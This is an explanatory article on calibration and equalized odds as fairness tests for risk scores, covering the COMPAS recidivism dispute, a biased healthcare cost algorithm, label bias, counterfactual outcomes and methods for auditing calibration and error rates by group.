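# Calibration and Equalized Odds as Tests of Fairness in Algorithmic Decisions

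## Risk scores, decisions and two ways to test them for fairness

Calibration and equalized odds are two statistical criteria of fairness for systems that make predictions about people. Courts, lenders, hospitals and welfare offices use such systems to produce risk scores, which estimate how likely a person is to be arrested again, default on a loan or fall ill. Officials then use the scores to help decide whom to detain, refuse or treat. A score is calibrated within groups if it matches the actual rate of the predicted outcome in each group. For example, 80% of the people who score 0.8 have the outcome, whether they are men or women, Black or white. Decisions satisfy equalized odds if people with the same outcome had the same chance of a wrong decision, whatever their group.

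When the outcome is more common in one group than in another, no imperfect score can satisfy both calibration and equalized odds, though both sound like basic requirements for a decent system. The modern literature grew out of a case in which a score used in a Florida county came close to satisfying calibration but clearly failed equalized odds.

### Scores, thresholds and the four possible results

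The outcome is the event that the score predicts. Each person's record marks it as positive if it happened and negative if it did not, so in risk work the positive outcome is usually unwelcome, such as a new arrest or a default. Studies of hiring and admissions tend to label the welcome outcome positive, which changes what a false positive is. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, that this inversion often causes confusion. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the positive outcome.

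A risk score is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates a person's chance of having the outcome. A system calculates it from recorded features such as age, earlier arrests or income, and these features limit how accurate it can be. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) models this limit by treating people with identical features as indistinguishable to the system. The fraction of those people who have the outcome is their true risk. If it is 0.3, three in ten of them have the outcome, but no score built on the same features can identify which ones.

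A risk score may be a number such as 0.62, but a judge has to either detain a defendant or release them. Somebody therefore has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which the system flags a person. A flag may lead to a night in jail or a visit from a nurse, depending on what the system is used for. Once the follow-up period is over, each person falls into one cell of a two-by-two table, according to whether the system flagged them and whether the predicted outcome occurred.

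| | Has the outcome | Does not have the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| **Not flagged** | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Auditors compute rates from these four counts, and the choice of denominator determines what each rate measures. Dividing by the column totals gives the error rates. The false positive rate, FP/(FP+TN), is the share of people without the outcome whom the system flagged, and the false negative rate, FN/(FN+TP), is the share of people with the outcome whom it did not flag. Dividing by the row totals gives the predictive values. The positive predictive value, TP/(TP+FP), is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, and the negative predictive value, TN/(TN+FN), is the share of unflagged people who do not.

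The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of flagged people who lack the outcome, which is one minus the positive predictive value. If a system flags 100 people and 40 of them lack the outcome, that share is 40 percent. If 400 people in the whole population lack the outcome, the false positive rate is 40 of 400, or 10 percent.

An invented population of two groups, each of 600 people, will serve as a running example. The score takes only two values.

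| Group | Score | People | With the outcome | Without the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 300 | 60 | 240 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 500 | 100 | 400 |

In Group 1, 300 of the 600 people have the outcome, a base rate of 0.5. In Group 2, 180 of the 600 people have it, a base rate of 0.3.

### Two families of criteria

In this section, $A$ is a person's group, $Y$ is the outcome (1 or 0), $R$ is the score and $D$ is the decision (1 for a flag, 0 for none). One family of fairness criteria compares outcomes across groups among people with the same score or decision. The other compares scores or decisions across groups among people with the same outcome. Each family has versions for scores and a version for decisions.

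| | Hold the score or decision fixed | Hold the outcome fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests on scores** | Calibration within groups: $P(Y=1 \mid R=s, A=a) = s$ for every score $s$ and group $a$. Sufficiency: $P(Y=1 \mid R=s, A=a)$ is the same in every group | Separation: among people with $Y=y$, the distribution of $R$ is the same in every group. Balance: $E[R \mid Y=y, A=a]$ is the same in every group |
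| **Tests on decisions** | Predictive parity: $P(Y=1 \mid D=d, A=a)$ is the same in every group, for $d=0$ and $d=1$ | Equalized odds: $P(D=1 \mid Y=y, A=a)$ is the same in every group, for $y=0$ and $y=1$ |

Sufficiency means that once an official knows a person's score $R$, learning the person's group $A$ adds no information about the outcome $Y$, written $Y \perp A \mid R$. Calibration within groups also requires each score to equal the fraction of people with that score in each group who have the outcome. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) distinguish the two conditions in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* and note that earlier papers had used "calibration" for both.

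The gap between them is small. A score that runs from 1 to 10 cannot be calibrated, since 7 is not a probability, but it can be sufficient. *Classification* contains a short proof that a sufficient score becomes a calibrated one when each value gives way to the rate of the outcome among the people who hold it. Sufficiency makes that rate the same in every group, so one conversion table serves everybody. For yes-or-no decisions, sufficiency becomes predictive parity: flagged people have the outcome equally often in each group, and so do unflagged people. (Some authors use the name for the first half alone, equal positive predictive values.)

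Separation reverses the condition, requiring that the group add no information about the score once an auditor knows the outcome, $R \perp A \mid Y$. For decisions, this means equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups, which is equalized odds. Kleinberg and colleagues use a weaker condition on scores, called balance, in their theorem. Balance requires only that groups have the same average score among people who have the outcome, and the same average score among people who do not.

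A score can pass a fairness test while the decisions based on it fail the matching test. For example, if a score is perfectly calibrated in two groups, but everyone above the threshold scores 0.6 in one group and 0.9 in the other, then 60 percent of flagged people in the first group have the outcome, compared with 90 percent in the second. The decisions therefore fail predictive parity. Similarly, balanced scores can lead to unequal error rates. If the people without the outcome all score 0.3 in one group, while in the other group half score 0.1 and half score 0.5, the averages are equal, but a threshold of 0.4 gives false positive rates of zero and 50 percent. Full separation ensures equal error rates at any shared threshold, because the whole score distributions match among people with the same outcome.

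Calibration is initially appealing because an official who sees a score has no reason to read it differently for different groups. The initial appeal of equal error rates is that people who never did the thing predicted should not face a higher risk of detention or refusal because of their group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that the maxim of treating like cases alike can support either kind of test. Which one it supports depends on whether two cases count as alike when they share a score or when they share an outcome.

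### The dispute over COMPAS

The two families of fairness tests came into conflict in the debate over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool from Northpointe, now Equivant. COMPAS computes several scores from a defendant's answers to a questionnaire and does not use race as an input. The recidivism score, which predicts reoffending, runs from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County, Florida, used the tool mainly in deciding whom to release before trial.

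In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), which accused the tool of bias against Black defendants. The article began with two people booked into the county jail. One was an 18-year-old Black woman with a few juvenile misdemeanors, who had grabbed a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend and dropped them when a woman ran after them. She scored 8. The other was a 41-year-old white man who had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools and had previously served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. He scored 3. Two years later she had no new charges, and he was in prison for stealing electronics from a warehouse, so her high score was a false positive and his low score a false negative. Two cases prove little by themselves, but the article's main claim was that the two kinds of error fell unevenly by race across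 the whole county.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* presents the evidence for the charge. The reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to criminal records up to April 2016. They counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, excluding traffic tickets and some municipal violations. For the error rates, they used the 7,214 people with a full two years of follow-up. They treated any score of 5 or more as a flag because, according to Northpointe's guide, medium and high scores draw more interest from supervision agencies. The analysts therefore chose the threshold themselves, and their figures describe COMPAS labels, not whom judges detained.

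| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| Negative predictive value | 65% | 71% |

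Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged. Among people who did have a new arrest, the tool missed almost half of the white defendants and just over a quarter of the Black defendants. Each gap is about 20 percentage points, so the tool fails both conditions of equalized odds. The predictive values are much closer. At either label, Black defendants had a new arrest somewhat more often than white defendants with the same label, which readers would not expect from the headline.

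Northpointe replied with a 37-page critique. As Liu and colleagues summarize it, the main argument was that the gap in false positive rates followed from the scores being calibrated by race. The company also complained that the reporters had neglected the base rate and passed off "model errors" as "target population errors". The second term means the share of flagged people who do not reoffend, or one minus the positive predictive value. By that measure, the errors were 37 percent for Black defendants and 41 percent for white defendants, a small gap in the opposite direction from the one ProPublica had found.

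ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defended the original comparison, but one of its new arguments was wrong. The reporters had computed the likelihood ratio of a flag, which is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate: 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. They concluded that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Their own table shows the opposite, with new arrests for 63 percent of flagged Black defendants and 59 percent of flagged white defendants. A likelihood ratio measures how much a flag should change the odds of a new arrest, and the two groups had different odds to begin with. Given a flag, the odds rose from about 1.06 to 1.7 for Black defendants and from 0.65 to 1.45 for white defendants. The response made a stronger argument about the threshold. Northpointe had objected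 to grouping medium scores with high ones, but when the reporters flagged only the high scores, the false positive rate for Black defendants was three times the rate for white defendants.

That September, three criminal justice researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, published the fullest defence of the tool from outside the company, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They took ProPublica's data on 5,278 Black and white defendants and ran the checks that testing specialists use for predictive bias, starting with how well the score ranks people. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random person with the outcome scores above a random person without it, with ties counting half. It was 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants. That result is reassuring about accuracy, but it doesn't directly test either family of criteria, because a score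 can rank people equally well in two groups and still be miscalibrated in one of them or produce unequal error rates.

Their next check comes much closer to sufficiency. They predicted new arrests from age, sex and race, and being Black multiplied the odds by 1.45. When they added the COMPAS score to the model, the multiplier fell to 1.09, too close to 1 to be statistically significant. Nor did the relation between score and arrest differ significantly in steepness between the groups. The raw rates of new arrest tell a similar story:

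| COMPAS label | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

The six-point gap at the low end is not trivial. But each label covers several scores, and Black defendants may have had higher scores within the low band, which could explain the gap.

Flores and colleagues also argued that a pretrial sample was the wrong one for testing the recidivism scale, because Northpointe had built it for people under supervision after conviction. They further objected to scoring COMPAS as if it made yes-or-no predictions, when it offers probabilities in three bands. That is a fair description of the tool but does less to defend it, because a court that acts on the score must turn it into a decision at some point. When they recalculated the error rates with medium and high scores both flagged, the false positive rates were 42 percent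 for Black defendants and 22 percent for white defendants. Flagging only high scores lowered the rates to 14 and 5 percent, so fewer people in both groups were wrongly flagged, but the ratio between the groups grew.

So the two sides mostly agreed about the numbers. Kleinberg and colleagues saw the dispute as a conflict between two fairness criteria. In their view, ProPublica had shown that COMPAS violated balance, and COMPAS's defenders had shown that it was calibrated. They proved that a score can have both properties only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

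### Where the criteria came from

The standards that Flores and colleagues applied come from educational testing. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, American researchers studied whether admission tests discriminated against Black students. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, defined a test as biased for a subgroup if its predictions are consistently too high or too low for that subgroup. To check, a researcher fits a regression line for each group, the straight line that best predicts college grades from test scores, and sees whether the lines coincide. Cleary did this for the SAT, the American college admission test, at three colleges. At the two in the east, the lines for Black and white students did not differ significantly. At the third, in the southwest, they did, and the test overpredicted Black students' grades. Liu and colleagues trace calibration as a fairness criterion to the journal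 version of *Test Bias* (Cleary, 1968) and to what researchers now call the Cleary criterion. In present terms, this criterion is sufficiency for averages, meaning that students with the same test score should have the same expected grade in every group.

The idea behind equalized odds dates from the 1970s, four decades before the name. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) recounts how critics then objected that Cleary's definition ignored the different false positive and false negative rates that appear when base rates differ. In 1976 Petersen and Novick considered equal true positive and true negative rates together, which is the same condition as equalized odds. Research on such definitions then largely stopped. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the name in October 2016, along with a method for adjusting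 an existing predictor to meet the criterion. It proposed equalized odds as an alternative to demographic parity, which requires that every group receive favourable decisions at the same rate. Demographic parity excludes even perfect predictions when base rates differ, whereas equalized odds always permits them. The paper also proposed a looser version, equal opportunity, under which people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in every group. (If default is the positive outcome, this requires only equal false positive rates.) An auditor can check either version using only each person's group, outcome and prediction, so the formula behind the score can stay secret, as it often does with commercial tools.

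## Checking the outcome that the score predicts

Calibration compares scores with recorded outcomes, and equalized odds compares groups' error rates among people with the same recorded outcome. Errors in the record therefore affect both tests. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of police who are unfairly more likely to decide that members of minorities have violated parole. Neither criterion prevents a classifier from preserving that bias, so an audit has to check the recorded outcomes before computing rates from them.

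### When the score predicts the wrong thing

The best-known case is a commercial score that helps American health systems choose patients for care management programmes, which offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its use at one hospital, where a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for enrolment and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrolment. The score did not use race. The researchers had more access than outsiders usually get to a commercial system. They had the score's inputs and predictions, along with the later medical and insurance records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

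At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. These gaps arose because the developers had trained the algorithm to predict a patient's total medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. The score was close to calibrated for costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995, so an auditor who checked calibration against cost alone would have passed the algorithm. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients, so a score that predicted cost equally well for both groups understated how ill Black patients were.

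Everyone in this sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues considered other explanations for the spending gap, including transport, competing demands from work and childcare, and Black patients' relationships with doctors. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that socioeconomic status and access to insurance were central to racial gaps in spending in the wider American population. Whatever causes these gaps, cost data pass them on to any model trained on them.

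The study's most quoted result is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. That figure comes from a simulation. The researchers repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The procedure never brings in a sicker white patient from below the threshold, so it gives a measure of the disparity and not a forecast of whom a better score would select. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, attribute the whole rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but when the researchers actually trained new models on different targets, the change was smaller:

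| Target of the new model | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target still nearly doubled the share of Black patients and made cost predictions modestly less accurate. Doctors had corrected little of the problem. The patients enrolled were 19.2 percent Black, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that drew patients at random within each band of the score.

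The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients of its own and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the company tried predicting an index that combined health and cost, and the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758.

Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, later studied the public version of the data, a synthetic copy that protects patients' privacy. They converted the score into a prediction of chronic illness and detected no error on average. They then searched automatically for badly predicted subgroups and found that the score underpredicted illness for the sickest third of the records and overpredicted it for the rest. Black patients were over-represented in that third, which explains part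 of the disparity, but a racial gap remained within it. So a better target may not be enough if the auditor checks only the overall average against it.

To detect a wrong target, an auditor needs a second measure that is closer to the purpose of the decision. The auditor then takes people with the same score and compares this measure across groups. Here, the chronic conditions were that second measure. Knowing how the developers chose the original target can help too. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, asks dataset makers to document who chose each label and how they generated it, and to flag proxies as having a high risk of bias. Ragnedda and Ruiu would have auditors also ask which alternatives the institution considered, since an audit that begins after the target is chosen may certify an unequal policy.

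### When the records miss more people in one group

Sometimes the target is right in principle, but officials observe it more often in one group than in another. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the records show whom the police arrested. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) cites heavier policing of poorer neighbourhoods and the underdiagnosis of patients who receive substandard care as sources of this problem.

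Uneven recording can make the recorded base rates of two groups differ even when their members offend at the same rate. In a hypothetical example, two new groups, A and B, each contain 600 people, of whom 180 (30 percent) offend. The police record 50 percent of offenders in Group A and 80 percent in Group B, and never record an innocent person. The recorded base rates are then 15 percent (90 people) in Group A and 24 percent (144 people) in Group B.

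Suppose the available features divide each group into 200 higher-risk people, of whom 120 offend, and 400 lower-risk people, of whom 60 offend. A system flags the higher-risk people in both groups. Suppose also that, within each group, the police are equally likely to record an offender whether or not the system flagged them.

| | Actual conduct, both groups | Records, Group A | Records, Group B |
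|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 15% | 24% |
| Rate among flagged people | 60% | 30% | 48% |
| Rate among unflagged people | 15% | 7.5% | 12% |
| False positive rate | 19% | 27% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 33% | 33% | 33% |

In both groups, 60 percent of the higher-risk people offend, but a score calibrated to these records would be 0.30 for those in Group A and 0.48 for those in Group B. With a shared threshold of 0.4, officials would detain 200 people from Group B and nobody from Group A.

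Error rates calculated from the records can also mislead. The flags in the table satisfy equalized odds exactly when measured against conduct, but when measured against the records, Group A, the less heavily policed group, has a higher false positive rate. This happens because many of its apparent false positives are offenders whom the police missed. The false negative rates are correct only because of the assumption that flagged and unflagged offenders are equally likely to enter the records. If the police watch flagged people more closely, those rates will be wrong too.

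Both sides of the COMPAS dispute have the same weakness, since ProPublica and Flores and colleagues both used new arrests as the outcome. This does not show that the recorded gap between Black and white defendants is an artefact of policing. Rates of 15 and 24 percent would also appear if the police recorded every offence and the groups offended at those rates, and researchers cannot distinguish the two situations from arrest records alone.

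Checking the recorded outcome requires evidence that doesn't depend on the officials who made the records. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) describes two such checks. In Seattle, researchers used surveys and field observation to estimate the racial make-up of people delivering drugs. They found that concentrating police in certain places led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. Another team used the movement of mobile phones to measure speeding, and found that ticketing varied between neighbourhoods even after adjusting for how much people there sped. If such data are too expensive to collect for everyone, a smaller sample can still serve as a check.

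Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use the term label bias for systematic error in the recorded outcome, whether it comes from a poor proxy such as cost or from uneven recording. Their main result is that giving a model more information can make it worse at predicting the true outcome, although developers usually assume that more information can only help. For example, two people may have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little to do with offending, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because fewer offences there lead to the same arrest record. They are still more likely to be arrested again, so a model that includes neighbourhood will predict arrests better but offending worse.

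The paper proves a general version. Let $Y$ be the recorded outcome and $Y^*$ the true one. One model, $f(X)=E[Y \mid X]$, uses the features $X$, and a fuller one, $f(X,Z)=E[Y \mid X,Z]$, adds the feature $Z$. Then

$$E[(f(X,Z)-Y^*)^2]-E[(f(X)-Y^*)^2] \;\ge\; -2\,E[\mathrm{Cov}(f(X,Z),\,Y^* \mid X)].$$

The left side is the fuller model's extra squared error in predicting the true outcome. If, among people with the same $X$, the fuller model's predictions tend to fall as the true outcome rises, the covariance is negative and the right side is positive, so adding $Z$ increases the error. If the model is linear in $Z$, it is therefore better to leave out a feature that, with the other features held fixed, is positively correlated with the recorded outcome and negatively correlated with the true one, or the reverse. If the records differ from the truth only by independent random noise, the usual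 advice to include more features still holds.

Half of the rule depends on the true outcome, which may be unobserved. For 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had real data on new arrests but had to simulate offending. Leaving out neighbourhood improved the prediction of offending under some assumptions about how neighbourhood and offending are related, and worsened it under others. Such simulations can show how much the result depends on the assumption, but not which assumption is true.

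The second test used the synthetic health data, which included a measure of the true outcome. It compared two models trained to predict cost by how many patients with at least three chronic diseases in the following year each would enrol. The model given only current health found more of these patients at every programme size than the model also given past costs and demographics, and it enrolled more Black patients. A developer who has to use a biased target can therefore still reduce the harm by dropping features that reflect the bias more than the need.

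### When the decision changes or hides the outcome

An audit can be misleading even with the correct target and perfect records if earlier decisions have already affected the people it covers. A defendant in jail cannot reoffend in the community, and a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. In other cases the outcome can be recorded, but the intervention has changed it.

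In the running example, 300 people in Group 1 score 0.8, and 240 of them have the outcome. Suppose that nurses visit 150 of the 300, chosen at random, and that a visit halves a person's risk. The outcome then occurs for 120 of the people not visited and 60 of those visited, or 60 percent of the 300. If nobody visits Group 2, its rate at the same score stays at 80 percent. The score now seems to overstate risk in Group 1, though it has not changed. With a flag at 0.8, the false positive rate in Group 1 also rises, from 60 of the 300 people without the outcome to 120 of 360, because each person whose outcome a visit prevented counts as a false positive.

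Giving both groups the same access to help doesn't remove the problem. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a class in which boys and girls are equally likely to get a tutor, but tutoring helps only the boys. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will show a higher false positive rate for boys.

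Their solution is to test the score against what would have happened without the intervention. Write $Y^0$ for a person's outcome if officials do not intervene and $Y^1$ for the outcome if they do. Only one of the two ever occurs. A score $R$ is calibrated to the untreated outcome if, for every score $s$ and group $a$,

$$P(Y^0=1 \mid R=s,\,A=a)=s.$$

The error rates change in the same way, so the false positive rate becomes the share of people with $Y^0=0$ whom the system flags. "Untreated" means released in a bail decision and approved in a loan decision.

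$Y^0$ is missing for everyone on whom officials acted, so an auditor has to estimate it. Coston and colleagues set out three assumptions that this estimate requires. Let $T=1$ if officials intervened, and let $X$ be the recorded features.

- **Consistency:** the recorded outcome is $Y^1$ for people who received the intervention and $Y^0$ for everyone else, and acting on one person does not affect another's outcome.
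- **Exchangeability:** among people with the same $X$, the decision to intervene is unrelated to $Y^0$. The features must therefore include everything that influenced both.
- **Positivity:** everyone had some chance of being left alone, so $P(T=1 \mid X)<1$.

Exchangeability is the hardest assumption to defend, and no test on the data can confirm it. If a judge detains people partly because of something said in court that never reached the file, the released defendants will be safer than detained defendants with similar files, and the estimate of the detained defendants' risk will be too low. Positivity fails if a lender rejects everyone below a fixed income, because no applicant below that income ever received a loan. The auditor can drop such cases, but then the audit no longer covers them.

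If the assumptions hold, people whom officials left alone can stand in for similar people on whom they acted. Coston and colleagues recommend what statisticians call a doubly robust estimate. It combines a model $m(X)$ of the untreated risk with a model $\pi(X)$ of the chance of intervention:

$$\hat{Y}^0_i = m(X_i)+\frac{1-T_i}{1-\pi(X_i)}\,\bigl(Y_i-m(X_i)\bigr).$$

For a person who received the intervention, the second term is zero and the estimate is the model's prediction. For anyone else, the formula adds the error in that prediction, with extra weight if similar people usually received the intervention. If 75 percent of them did, the error is multiplied by four. The auditor then averages these values within each group and band of scores and compares the result with the scores, as in an ordinary calibration curve. The method is called doubly robust because it gives the right average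 if either of the two models is correct and there is enough data. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) uses the same estimate to test medical risk scores.

The choice of outcome can reverse the conclusion about a score. Coston and colleagues first simulated 100,000 cases, so they knew each case's outcome both with and without treatment. A model trained on observed outcomes performed better against those outcomes than a model trained to predict untreated risk, although the second model was in fact better. They then analysed more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The intervention was an investigation, and the outcome was another referral within six months. The model of untreated risk seemed poorly calibrated by race when checked against observed outcomes, because Black families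 were more likely to be investigated, which lowered the chance of another referral. When checked against estimated untreated outcomes, it was well calibrated for Black and white cases, while the model trained on observed outcomes underestimated risk for both.

That second comparison somewhat favours the model of untreated risk, since the model and the estimated outcomes used to judge it rely on the same assumptions. The researchers therefore looked at the children whom social workers eventually removed from home, a group that should have scored high. If half of all calls had been selected for investigation, the conventional model would have screened out nearly 50 percent of these cases, and the model of untreated risk 27 percent. Removal is a decision by officials, so this check is not fully independent either, but it doesn't rely on the estimated outcomes.

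## Measuring calibration and error rates in each group

Once an auditor trusts the recorded outcome, they choose a sample of people on whom to test the score. The sample should leave out anyone whose record the developer used to build the score, because a model usually fits its training data better than new data.

### Testing calibration

A detailed score rarely gives many people exactly the same value, so the auditor first sorts each group's scores into bins. The bins can cover equal ranges, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, or hold equal numbers of people. Equal ranges are easier to read but may leave almost nobody in the top bins of a low-risk group.

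For each bin, the auditor plots the share of people who had the outcome against the average score, with a separate line for each group. This is called a calibration curve, or reliability diagram. If the score is calibrated, every line follows the diagonal, apart from chance variation. The score overstates a group's risk where the group's line is below the diagonal and understates it where the line is above. If the lines coincide but don't follow the diagonal, the score is sufficient but not calibrated. For a 1-to-10 score like COMPAS, the auditor can check only whether the lines coincide.

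A common summary of the curve is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps between scores and outcomes:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_a=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar y_b-\bar s_b\bigr|.$$

Here $n$ is the number of people in group $a$, and $n_b$ is the number of them in bin $b$. Among those $n_b$ people, $\bar y_b$ is the share who had the outcome and $\bar s_b$ is the average score. The formula doesn't show whether the scores in each bin are too high or too low, so an auditor should report the curve as well.

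Estimates of this kind tend to be too high in small groups. They count gaps in either direction as positive, so chance deviations add up instead of canceling. Suppose the two groups in the running example are random samples from larger populations in which exactly 80 percent of people who score 0.8 have the outcome. By chance alone, the observed rate would differ from 80 percent by an average of 1.8 percentage points among the 300 people in Group 1 with that score, and by 3.2 points among the 100 in Group 2. In a group with only ten such people, the average gap would be about 10 points. The score would seem worst calibrated for the smallest group, even though the groups differ only in sample size.

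Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, reduce this bias by combining two existing corrections. One squares the gaps and subtracts the part that chance would be expected to produce. If the true outcome rate in a bin is $p_b$, the squared gap is on average $(p_b-\bar s_b)^2$ plus a noise term, $p_b(1-p_b)/n_b$, which grows as the bin gets smaller. The data supply an estimate of the noise, so the corrected error is the square root of

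$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\left[(\bar y_b-\bar s_b)^2-\frac{\bar y_b(1-\bar y_b)}{n_b-1}\right].$$

If 84 of the 100 people in Group 2 who score 0.8 had the outcome, the raw gap in that bin would be 4 points and the corrected gap would be about 1.6 points. A negative total means the gaps are no larger than chance would typically produce.

The other correction chooses the number of bins. Errors can cancel out inside wide bins, and narrow bins contain too few people. The method uses the largest number of bins for which the outcome rate still rises from each bin to the next, and Petersen and colleagues also require at least ten people in every bin. They tested the combined measure on simulated scores, some perfectly calibrated and some badly calibrated, and repeated each experiment 100 times. The standard measures with 15 fixed bins were strongly biased, especially for calibrated scores in small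 samples, and the combined measure did best of those compared. The method assumes that risk rises with the score. If risk dips somewhere in one group, the method may widen the bins until the dip disappears.

Even a corrected estimate needs a confidence interval. Petersen and colleagues calculate one with the bootstrap. They draw people at random from a group's data, allowing repeats, until the new sample is as large as the original, and then recalculate the error. They do this 200 times and take the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval. They advise reporting an interval for each group, because a single difference or ratio between groups does not show how uncertain each group's figure is. In their data on young offenders, the intervals for small groups were too wide to tell whether the score was fair.

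### Testing error rates

Error rates depend on the threshold, so the auditor starts with the one that officials actually use. At that threshold, the auditor calculates both error rates in each group. For a rate $r$ measured on $m$ people, an approximate 95 percent interval is

$$r\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{m}}.$$

$m$ is the denominator of the rate being estimated. Group 2 has 600 members, but $m$ is 180 for its false negative rate because only 180 of them had the outcome.

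With a threshold of 0.5, the running example passes one test and fails the other:

| | Group 1 (95% interval) | Group 2 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome rate among people who score 0.8 | 0.80 (0.75–0.85) | 0.80 (0.72–0.88) |
| Outcome rate among people who score 0.2 | 0.20 (0.15–0.25) | 0.20 (0.16–0.24) |
| False positive rate | 0.20 (0.15–0.25) | 0.048 (0.027–0.068) |
| False negative rate | 0.20 (0.15–0.25) | 0.56 (0.48–0.63) |

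The scores match the outcome rates exactly in both groups. Everyone who scores 0.8 is flagged, so the positive predictive value is also 0.8 in both. But a person without the outcome is four times as likely to be flagged in Group 1 as in Group 2, and the system misses more than half of the people in Group 2 who have the outcome. The error-rate intervals for the two groups don't overlap, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference in either error rate.

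The auditor repeats the calculation over a range of thresholds, since officials may change the threshold later or may never have set a formal one. This adds little in the running example, because any threshold above 0.2 and up to 0.8 flags the same people. A lower threshold flags everybody and a higher one flags nobody, which equalizes the error rates but makes the score useless. For a score with more distinct values, a plot of both error rates against the threshold shows whether a gap between groups appears at only one threshold.

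### Why ordinary training favours calibration

Most developers train a model to make its prediction errors as small as possible, with no fairness constraint, and this tends to produce calibrated scores. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.7 to a set of people of whom 80 percent have the outcome. Its average squared error for them is 0.17. Raising the score to 0.8 reduces the error to 0.16, the lowest possible with a single score. If the model's inputs distinguish the groups, directly or through other features, training corrects the scores within each group in the same way.

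Liu and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem. Their benchmark is the best possible score that uses both the recorded features $X$ and the group $A$, which is $E[Y\mid X,A]$. Let $\Delta$ be the extra loss of a score $f$ compared with that benchmark. When the loss is squared error, the average calibration gap is limited by

$$E\bigl[\,|f(X)-E[Y\mid f(X),A]|\,\bigr]\le 4\sqrt{\Delta}.$$

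For a single group that makes up a share $q$ of the population, the limit on the average calibration gap is $2\sqrt{\Delta/q}$, so the guarantee is weaker for smaller groups. With an extra loss of 0.0001, the limit is about 0.03 for a group that makes up half the population and 0.10 for one that makes up 4 percent. Liu and colleagues also proved that the square root is unavoidable in the worst case. They constructed a problem in which using a hundred times as much training data cuts the extra loss about a hundredfold but the calibration gap only about tenfold.

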